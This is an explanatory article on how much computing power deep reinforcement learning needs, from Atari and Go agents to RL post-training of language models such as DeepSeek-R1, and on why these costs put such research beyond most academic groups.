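# Computing power as a barrier to reinforcement-learning research outside large laboratories

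## What is deep reinforcement learning, and why does it need so much compute?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, instead of being told which action is right. A training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In deep RL, the system is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers have trained networks this way to play video games and board games, to control robots and, more recently, to solve mathematical and programming problems in words. The method needs a lot of compute, the processing power used for training and experiments. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal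 and Taylor, 2018) described computing infrastructure as a major bottleneck, especially for most companies and academic groups.

### The loop in a game of Pong

Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, has two paddles and a ball. Reinforcement-learning researchers run it inside the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play Atari games. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists six actions, including moving the paddle either way and doing nothing. The program receives the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, or 100,800 numbers, three for each pixel. It gains points when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses points when the ball gets past its own.

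Researchers call the game the environment, the screen image the observation, the joystick move the action and the change in score the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the image and outputs a probability for each of the six moves. The computer picks a move at random according to those probabilities, the game advances, and a new image appears. A recorded attempt of this kind is called a rollout.

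At first the weights are random and the paddle twitches. After a batch of games the training procedure changes the weights, and play starts again with the new policy. A basic update rule, REINFORCE, reads:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The symbol θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on seeing screen s. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. G is the return, the sum of the rewards after the action, usually with later rewards counting a little less. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The update makes the action more probable if the return was positive and less probable if it was negative.

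Suppose the paddle hits the ball and the point comes 60 frames later. The rule credits the hit, but also every useless movement in between. After one game, the update is mostly noise. Over thousands of games, hitting the ball precedes a point more often than the useless movements do, so the updates gradually favor hitting it. Assigning credit is harder in other games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues noted in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that feedback on an action may arrive only after many thousands of time steps.

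Their system, the first to learn Atari games with a deep network from raw pixels, used a different update rule, Q-learning. The network predicts how much future reward each action will bring, and the program usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The programmers did not give the network the position of the ball or the paddle. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes learning to choose joystick actions directly from pixels, without hand-made features, as the paper's main advance. This approach also requires more computation, since the network must learn both to recognise the ball and to play the game from the same sparse rewards.

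### Low sample efficiency

Dorner (2021) defined sample efficiency as 1/S in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, where S is the number of samples (steps of experience) an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. S is large in deep RL. A common training length for one Atari game is 200 million frames, or around 925 hours of real-time play according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). The human players usually used for comparison had two hours to get used to each game.

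Ambitious projects went far beyond that budget. Dorner found that the largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold after 2015, to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play. Over the same period, algorithms needed fewer and fewer samples to achieve the same result on Atari, with their sample efficiency doubling every 10 to 18 months. Efficiency has continued to improve. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports an agent that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for its predecessor. The agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reached human level on average across 26 games with two hours of play. At the time, no agent had matched people on all 26 games without far more data.

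Fewer samples do not always mean less compute. Mnih and colleagues stored past play in a memory and sampled from it at random, so that one recorded step could be used in many updates. An algorithm can therefore learn from less play by doing more arithmetic on each step, and much of the work on sample efficiency does this or uses larger networks. The tradeoff is worthwhile for a robot, because every attempt takes real time and may break something, but it may not be for a video game that runs thousands of times faster than real time.

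### Simulators and network updates

For Atari games, all this experience comes from an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. The emulator traditionally runs on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer. The network runs on a GPU, a graphics chip that performs many arithmetic operations at once.

In 2013, advancing the emulator by a frame took much less computation than choosing a move, so Mnih and colleagues had their network choose only every few frames and repeated the move in between. GPUs have since become so fast that the emulator is often the bottleneck. In *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on the GPU itself. On a test set of 15 games, the fastest CPU-based software peaked at about 360,000 steps per second on two server processors with 128 cores between them. The rewritten games ran at a million steps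 per second or more on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The team aimed to make the games as hard to learn as the originals, not to copy them exactly, and checked the difficulty by comparing learning curves.

Updating the network also takes computation. For each update, the computer takes a small batch of recorded steps (32 in the 2013 system), runs them through the network, compares the output with what happened, and works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. The computation needed grows with the number of weights. The layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues give imply about 680,000 weights. A language model with 8 billion weights, a modest size today, has more than ten thousand times as many.

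### Settings and seeds

So far the costs belong to a single training run. A research result needs many runs.

Every RL algorithm has hyperparameters, numbers that a person must choose before training starts. The GitHub user karpathy has posted a short Pong-playing program that opens with five of them: 200 neurons in the hidden layer, 10 episodes per update, a learning rate of 0.0001, a discount factor of 0.99 for later rewards and a decay rate of 0.99 inside the update rule. Trying just three values of each in every combination would take 3⁵ = 243 training runs. Researchers can sample combinations at random instead, or let an optimiser propose them, but they cannot skip the search, because a bad learning rate can make a good algorithm perform poorly. If researchers tune their new method carefully but not the old one they compare it with, the new one will also tend to win.

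Two runs of the same algorithm with the same settings can end far apart by chance. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare such runs to individual rats of one breed in a maze. Each run starts with random network weights and then learns from a different stream of experience, which depends partly on the agent's own actions. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how the algorithm performs on average.

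Researchers often use fewer seeds than methodological papers recommend. Five is common, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses five on each of 26 Atari games. Patterson and colleagues argue that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim. In one of their examples, an algorithm of the 2013 type on a small task, it took about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the average well. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times the compute. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows how to calculate the number of seeds from the risk of a wrong conclusion that a researcher will accept. Reliably picking the best of several algorithms can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and task, according to *Position* (2024).

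One remedy that needs less computing is to drop the best and worst quarter of the results and average the rest, which gives the interquartile mean. This statistic is steadier when there are few runs. Patterson and colleagues accept it for averages across many games, where a trivial or impossible game would distort the overall result, but warn against using it to do fewer runs within one task. Some of their agents in a moon-landing game flew off into space and never came back, and discarding those runs would hide a defect in the algorithm.

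### Adding up the bill

The pieces multiply:

chip-hours = tasks × seeds × settings tried × hours per run × chips per run

A hypothetical study that tests 20 settings on 10 games with 5 seeds each, at 10 hours per run on one GPU, needs 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 14 months on a single chip. In practice, researchers shorten the search for the best setting. If they try the 20 settings on only 2 games with 2 seeds, and then run the best one in full, the total falls to 800 + 500 = 1,300 GPU-hours. But the chosen setting may suit only those two games, or may have scored well by chance. Published totals often leave out the search. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) estimated the computing time for a well-known Atari study by multiplying games by days per game by five runs, and noted that tuning would add to this figure.

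Costs in this field come in several units:

- A CPU-day is one processor core running for a day. It suits work in which the simulator dominates.
- A GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour. An hour on a new data-centre chip buys many times the arithmetic of an hour on an old or consumer one, so the figure means little without the model of chip.
- A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A count of FLOP measures the arithmetic in a training run whatever the hardware. It leaves out time when chips stand idle, and usually the simulator too.

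The amount of compute a run uses is different from the time it takes. A run of 100 hours on one chip and a run of one hour on 100 chips both use 100 chip-hours, but a group with one chip can do only the first.

### Spreading the work over many machines

Large projects shorten the wait by running play and policy updates on separate machines. *IMPALA* (2018) set out the classic arrangement, in which many machines, called actors, only play. Each actor fetches the latest copy of the policy, plays a fixed number of steps and sends the record to a central machine, the learner, which computes the updates on one or more GPUs. The survey *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the actors do not wait for the learner to finish, so adding actors yields more experience per second.

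Records reach the learner after a lag, during which the policy may have changed several times, so the data show what an older policy did. IMPALA corrects for this by weighting the records. Experiments remained large, but parallel hardware of this kind made them faster, which explains much of how the field could use so many samples. By Dorner's figures, the number of frames that the leading systems processed per second rose 1,900-fold between early 2015 and late 2019.

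### The same loop on a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before RL begins, it has already learned to predict text from a large body of writing, so its first attempts are not random. In the current form of the loop, as Barber and Denain describe it for the research group Epoch AI, the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the scores are used to update the model's weights. The prompt takes the place of the Pong screen, the tokens are the moves, and the reward might be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

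A widely used update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and the grader gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The rule then computes an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes, so a sound step in a wrong solution is made less probable along with the error, just as a good hit is in a lost game of Pong.

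The full objective, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives it, is the expected value of

(1/G) Σ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and training seeks to maximise it. Here ρᵢ is the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which keeps single updates small. The last term is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the model as it was before RL. Some large runs omit it, including those of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

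Subtracting the group's average replaces a second network that older methods train to predict the expected reward. Removing that network saves compute, according to *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026). However, the model must then write many answers to every prompt. If all of them are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the compute used to sample them is wasted, as *Demystifying OPD* (2026) points out. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers will contain no success in 72% of cases, and a group of 64 will contain none in 27%. People who build training tasks told Barber and Denain that they look for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

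Khatri and colleagues used 48 prompts with 16 answers each for one update, and allowed up to 14,336 tokens per answer, so a single update could use 11 million tokens. Generating the answers is often the slowest part of training. *ReFlow* (2026) cites an estimate that it takes around 80% of total training time, while in one example from *CTRL* (2026) it takes about 56%. A mathematics problem needs no simulator, but the model answering it has billions of weights, so generating answers requires GPUs, as training does.

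Developers therefore split the loop here too, with some GPUs generating answers and others training, as in the system described in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). If the two groups take turns, most of the hardware sits idle until the slowest answer in each batch is finished, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains. Discarding the slow answers would lose useful training data, since *DORA* (2026) observes that the longest are often the most valuable. Running both groups continuously removes much of the waiting but brings back the lag between player and learner. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the trainers run up to eight updates ahead. Even so, on four Nvidia H100 GPUs split two and two, CTRL's measurements show the chips active only 83% of the time. Running both jobs on every chip raised that to 96%.

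## What did the landmark game-playing results cost, and could anyone repeat them?

Between 2016 and 2019, deep RL systems progressed from Atari games to top-level play in Go and in two complicated video games with professional players, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Most of this work came from two companies, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. Their papers give enough detail to work out much of the compute involved. These figures reflect the hardware and methods of the time. Chips have since become much faster, and researchers have found ways to reach some of the same scores with less compute.

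### Atari: A3C and Rainbow

A3C, a 2016 algorithm from DeepMind, needed less computing power than earlier methods to learn Atari games. Those methods took 8 to 10 days per game on an Nvidia K40 GPU, and a distributed system called Gorila used 130 machines. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained A3C on 16 CPU cores in a single machine, without a GPU. Sixteen copies of the game ran in parallel, and each sent updates to one shared network. After four days of training per game, A3C had the highest mean score over 57 games among the methods compared, but not the highest median.

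The budget for the full Atari benchmark follows from these numbers:

- 16 cores × 4 days = 64 CPU-days per game
- 64 CPU-days × 57 games = 3,648 CPU-days
- 3,648 CPU-days × 5 seeds = 18,240 CPU-days

The last line is hypothetical, since Mnih and colleagues report no five-seed study of all 57 games. They trained two versions of the network on the full set, for a total of 114 runs and 7,296 CPU-days. They also ran A3C and three related algorithms 50 times on each of five games, or 1,000 runs in all, to see how much the algorithms depended on the learning rate and on chance. A university group with one 16-core machine would need 228 days for one pass through the 57 games and just over three years for five.

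Rainbow, also from DeepMind, went back to the GPU. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six published improvements to deep Q-learning in one agent. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert, its median score over the 57 games was 223%, compared with 79% for the original method. Obando-Ceron and Castro, who later repeated the study on much smaller tasks, estimated what this evidence had cost:

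57 games × 5 days × 5 runs = 1,425 days, or 34,200 GPU-hours on an Nvidia P100

The sum leaves out tuning and is a reconstruction from their own figure of five days per game and the customary five runs. Hessel and colleagues report about 10 days for a full run on a single GPU, without naming the chip, and their main text does not give the number of repeat runs. At 10 days per game and five runs, the total would be 68,400 GPU-hours.

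The estimate also covers only the finished agent. To find out which of the six improvements mattered, the DeepMind team ran an ablation study, training six more versions on all 57 games, each with one improvement removed. Training all seven agents just once per game would take 3,990 GPU-days, or about 96,000 GPU-hours, at 10 days per game, and about 48,000 GPU-hours at five. The well-known figure of 34,200 is therefore probably too low for the whole study, even without counting tuning. Tuning was modest, because the team judged that there were too many combinations of settings to search and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand. It tried three learning rates, for example.

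Obando-Ceron and Castro concluded that only a large laboratory could have produced the result. They compared the price of a P100 chip, around $6,000 at the time, with an average minimum wage in South America of about $313 a month. One chip therefore cost roughly 20 months' wages, and the 1,425 days of computation would take almost four years on a single chip.

The computing power required has since fallen. In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, Schmidt and Schmied (2021) came close to Rainbow's original median score with a twentieth of the data and 7.5 hours of training on one GPU. If 7.5 hours is the time for one game, 57 games with five seeds each would take about 2,100 GPU-hours.

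### IMPALA, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The largest configuration of *IMPALA*, DeepMind's 2018 actor-and-learner system, used 500 CPUs to feed a single P100 GPU and processed 250,000 frames per second, or 21 billion a day. With a small network, the standard 200 million frames of one Atari game took less than an hour.

IMPALA also used less compute than A3C. On a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, IMPALA with 150 actors and one learner GPU took about 10 hours to reach the performance that A3C with 210 workers approached after 7.5 days. That is about 63 actor-days against 1,575 worker-days. But DeepMind used the faster system to run larger experiments, and for its best results it trained a population of 24 agents and adjusted their settings as they learned. If all 24 ran at once with 150 actors each, they would need 3,600 actors and 24 GPUs, so the figure of 500 CPUs understates what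 the research needed.

An outside group could still use the method, because DeepMind published the code. *IMPALA* reports that the method processed 21,000 to 24,000 frames per second, around a tenth of its top speed, on one machine with 48 CPUs and one GPU.

OpenAI's Dota 2 project was far larger. In Dota 2, two teams of five play matches that last about 45 minutes. In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that its system, OpenAI Five, had started to beat amateur teams. Training ran on 128,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs, which The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) identified as P100s on Google's cloud service. The system played 180 years' worth of Dota against itself every day.

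OpenAI's Dota training used 128,000 CPU-days each day. At that rate, the 18,240 CPU-days for the whole hypothetical five-seed A3C study would be used in less than three and a half hours. The game accounts for much of the difference. Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and according to OpenAI each tick of the game takes milliseconds to compute, compared with nanoseconds for chess or Go. OpenAI also saved compute by giving the network about 20,000 numbers describing the state of the match instead of the screen image. Drawing the screen for every training game would have taken thousands of GPUs.

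OpenAI Five lost its matches at The International, the main Dota tournament, in August 2018. The version that beat the world champions in April 2019 had used eight times as much training compute, according to OpenAI, and had played about 45,000 years of Dota. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its training took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days in total. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so this is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs computed the training updates while a separate pool of GPUs computed the moves. Even so, the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

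OpenAI then repeated its own result by training a new system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code. During the ten-month original run, the team had changed the network, the training settings and the version of the game more than twenty times, carrying over the trained weights each time. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions. Judging from the batch sizes in the paper, about 512 GPUs computed the updates.

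An outsider could not have done it for that price. Berner and colleagues explain that Rerun depended on lessons from the original run, including its code and settings. Someone starting without these would also have to pay for at least part of the search that produced them. OpenAI could not afford to test everything either. The team set many details of the system, some large, for historical reasons or after preliminary trials, without full ablations. The tests it did publish on batch size and data quality used an eighth of Rerun's scale and covered about a week of early training. They show which choices speed up early learning, but not how much each choice mattered in the final system.

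DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and command armies. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe, it first learned to imitate recorded human games, which already placed it above 84% of human players. RL then took it above 99.8% of ranked players. For this stage DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents, each on 32 third-generation TPUs (chips that Google designs for neural networks) for 44 days:

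12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days = 16,896 TPU-days, or about 405,000 TPU-hours

The total covers the TPUs but not the processors that ran the game. Only three of the agents, one for each of the game's playable races, were meant to play against people. The other nine trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so three quarters of the TPU time went into opponents. In a smaller test, adding such opponents raised the main agents' rating by almost 300 points, a gap at which the stronger player wins most games.

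An earlier AlphaStar had used 16 TPUs per agent for 14 days, according to a DeepMind statement that bit-tech quotes. Computing time per agent thus rose from 224 to 1,408 TPU-days between the two versions. Like OpenAI, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind tested the components of their system in a reduced setting, using one map and one pairing of races and limiting the RL runs to 10 billion steps.

### Outsiders repeat AlphaGo Zero

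The most visible attempt by outsiders to repeat a landmark result was in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these outputs to look ahead. The network then learns to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search rated highest. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

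Self-play requires a lot of computation because of the search. An Atari agent runs its network once per move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaGo Zero, explored 1,600 continuations per move, or 240,000 in a 150-move game. Reusing saved evaluations removes about a fifth of the work, which leaves nearly 200,000 network evaluations per training game. Each game yields a single win or loss to learn from, along with the moves.

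Many of the ideas behind the AlphaGo systems were old. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces both self-play training and the use of a neural network to narrow down the moves to the late 1990s. But the paper calls the scale of AlphaGo's computing resources and human design effort unprecedented, and anyone who wanted to repeat the work needed a substitute for both.

Facebook had enough hardware of its own to train ELF OpenGo. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that the program trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, reached superhuman strength and beat professional players. That is 28,000 GPU-days, or 672,000 GPU-hours, about 20 times the P100 estimate for Rainbow, although the comparison is rough because the chips may differ. Facebook released the program as open source. The Chinese company Tencent built another version, PhoenixGo, and *Learning to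 Play* notes that it is also public, with a trained network.

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and its sister project for chess, Leela Chess Zero, relied on volunteers. The code came without a trained network, so contributors donated time on their own GPUs to compute one. This was practical because self-play games are independent of each other and can run on thousands of separate home computers. The resulting networks belonged to the community, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* counts the method as a success in both games.

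Leela Zero was only a partly independent repeat, because some of the compute behind it came from a large company. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* points out that at various points Leela Zero also learned from games by Facebook's stronger ELF networks, which probably sped up its progress. The volunteer project could do this because Facebook had made its networks public.

These projects show that the published method works when other developers implement it. They are weaker evidence about the details, since their developers wrote new code and made their own choices where the published description left gaps. They also did not make this kind of research accessible to an ordinary university group. Facebook and Tencent are large companies, and a volunteer project depends on a goal that attracts many people, which a superhuman Go program does more easily than repeated runs of an ablation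 study.

Better algorithms later reduced the computation needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* introduced KataGo, which needed about a fiftieth as many network evaluations in self-play as ELF to reach a given strength. If GPU time fell by the same factor, ELF's 28,000 GPU-days would shrink to about 560. KataGo also won 246 of 400 games against ELF's final network, with 9 seconds per move on one Nvidia V100 GPU.

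### The complaint about compute

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, who worked at the Canadian laboratory Borealis AI, wrote their survey while these results were appearing. They objected to missing information as well as to the scale of the computing. They found that most papers on training several agents together did not report processor use, memory or running time, and that few papers in deep RL generally studied the computational demands of recent algorithms. One of their examples is a project that used 64 workers for 100 hours to teach simulated bodies to move. The original paper did not make clear how many CPUs each worker used, so they had to presume it was one, which gives a total of about 267 CPU-days.

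The complaint that papers don't report their computing applies less to the landmark papers. Mnih and colleagues reported how many cores and days they used to train A3C, and the later papers on OpenAI Five and AlphaStar state their main training budgets. These papers tend to leave out the computing used outside the final run, such as for tuning and failed attempts.

The survey proposes that researchers report the computational demands of their methods so that others can compare them fairly. It also proposes that the field give more weight to new algorithmic ideas than to the amount of compute behind a result, which the authors say would require high-quality reviewers. Reviewers can compare scores at a glance, but they have to understand a method to judge whether the idea or the hardware produced the improvement.

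Researchers willing to report their compute would still have to decide what to count. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues ask whether researchers should count the algorithm's compute separately from the environment's, and how they should count outside data. The first question matters for OpenAI Five because most of its CPU cores ran Dota. AlphaStar started from human games, which DeepMind used no compute to produce, so it raises the second question. Their survey describes AlphaStar's scale as 200 years of StarCraft play, but that is a measure of experience, and readers cannot work out the number of chips from it.

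The authors also defended expensive research. They wrote that projects such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar show what becomes possible as data and compute grow, while methods that need less compute can still help solve real-world problems. They cited one effort to train agents on a machine with eight CPUs and one GPU.

OpenAI's experience supports the first part of this. Researchers had generally believed that games as long as Dota would require fundamentally new methods, such as planning at several levels. OpenAI had expected the same, but found that an existing algorithm could learn long-term strategy at sufficient scale. A group limited to small experiments could easily have kept the old belief, because the same algorithm would have failed at the scale available to it. KataGo supports the second part, but its developers already knew from AlphaGo Zero that the approach would work.

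## What does reinforcement learning on language models cost now?

The large game-playing projects used much of their compute to run the game. The most expensive RL is now done on language models. Developers call it RL post-training because it follows pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, describes RL as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant.

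### From the simulator to the model

Checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes almost no processor time, unlike running a match of Dota 2. Most of the computing now goes into producing the answer, because the computer must run the network once for every token. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Even at one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of chip memory in a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips. A research group with one such server could not fit the model in chip memory, let alone train it.

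Companies pay for this stage because it produces large gains. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published, compares several OpenAI models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 therefore came after pre-training. Some of it came from longer answers, since o1 and o3 write out their reasoning before they reply, but RL also taught them to use that extra length well.

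### The published budgets

DeepSeek disclosed its RL budget in chip-hours. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, learned to reason by RL without first imitating worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its training used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours:

512 chips × 198 hours = 101,376 GPU-hours

DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, which would take a single H800 more than 11 years. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours on the same chips, and preparing example answers for it took 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

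Khatri and colleagues put the R1-Zero run at 3.75% of the compute that DeepSeek used for pre-training. DeepSeek's table of training costs does not include this percentage, but other published figures support it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates from DeepSeek's technical report that pre-training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours (14.8 trillion tokens at about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion). R1-Zero's GPU-hours are 3.75% of that total if rounded to 100,000, and 3.8% if not rounded. The 147,000 hours for R1 and R1-Zero together are 5.5%.

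RL compute for OpenAI's reasoning models rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, according to Khatri and colleagues, who cite OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish the amount for o1, so nobody outside the company can convert this ratio into GPU-hours. Epoch AI, an outside organization, judges in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that RL was still a small fraction of total training cost for both models.

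Toby Ord used two of OpenAI's charts to estimate how much extra RL compute improves o1's performance. The charts show o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute spent on answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimated from the difference in slope that RL would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the second improvement. Epoch AI is cautious about this estimate because the charts have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. It also notes that better algorithms can steepen the curve. In much smaller experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If RL has become more efficient since o3, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Ord's figure is too pessimistic for current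 models.

Khatri and colleagues describe a similar leap in xAI's RL compute between Grok 3 and Grok 4, again as a ratio without a starting amount. These increases make R1-Zero a poor guide to the share of RL in later models. If a developer started with RL at DeepSeek's 3.75% of pre-training compute and raised it tenfold with the same pre-training, RL would equal 37.5% of pre-training compute.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, stated that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. They include some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports McCandlish's clarification that the limit covers RL as well as pre-training, so the amount of compute used for RL alone cannot be determined from it. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the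 largest models could exceed the limit, since the statement covers only "most" models.

Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note published by Willison (2025). That is a modest sum for a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable current models, but it is at least 30 times DeepSeek's $294,000. The DeepSeek figure leaves out pre-training.

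### Low chip utilisation

A GPU usually does less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pre-training. The standard measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the arithmetic the model requires divided by the arithmetic the chip could do in the same time at its peak speed.

Generating text uses a chip less efficiently than pre-training does. In pre-training the text already exists, so the chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once, and each weight it fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens. When the model generates an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must fetch the active weights again at every step and produces only one token per answer each time.

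An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so using its full arithmetic capacity takes roughly 300 operations per byte read. A weight stored in two bytes is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. Generating one answer at a time would therefore use about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

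Developers raise the figure by generating many answers at once, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. Memory limits how many answers they can generate together, because the chip must store intermediate results for every token of every unfinished answer. Long answers fill the memory, and as the short ones finish, each fetched weight is used for fewer answers. In one of DeepSeek's RL set-ups, each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer, for a maximum of 16.8 million tokens.

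Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume an MFU of 15–35% for pre-training. For RL they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, without explaining the difference. Their conversion from arithmetic to money is:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

With their peak speed for the H800, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a price of $2 per hour, the same 10²² FLOP of work costs very different amounts:

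| Type of work | Assumed MFU | H800 GPU-hours for 10²² FLOP | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15–35% | 8,000–19,000 | $16,000–37,000 |
| RL, main text | 5–20% | 14,000–56,000 | $28,000–112,000 |
| RL, appendix | 1–10% | 28,000–281,000 | $56,000–562,000 |

The MFU ranges are assumptions, since companies rarely publish measurements. They also differ from the 83% activity that the CTRL experiments recorded on four H100s, because a chip waiting for weights to arrive from memory counts as active but does little arithmetic.

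The share of compute that R1-Zero spent on RL depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or arithmetic. RL took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, but if it ran at 5–20% utilisation and pre-training at 25%, it took only about 0.8–3% as much arithmetic. On the same assumptions, R1-Zero's RL used roughly 2 to 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is similar to or less than the 6.7 × 10²² FLOP that OpenAI's Dota project used in 2019. However, R1-Zero also needed a pre-trained model that had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours to make.

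By the same formula, a run at Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 112 million H800 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation and cost about $225 million. Anthropic uses other chips, so its actual cost would differ.

### Research spending beyond the final run

All these budgets cover final runs, which produce the finished model. Before a final run, a company tests ideas at several scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. DeepSeek, for example, prepared for R1-Zero by experimenting with a model of 30 billion weights on Nvidia A100 chips, but its table of training costs doesn't list those experiments.

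Denain and Wu estimated what share of spending on research compute goes to final training runs at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their total spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Estimated share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
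|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion (estimated) | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (disclosed) | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (disclosed) | 12.3% | about $27 million |

At these shares, OpenAI's total research spending was about ten times the cost of its final runs, Z.ai's was about eight times and MiniMax's about four times.

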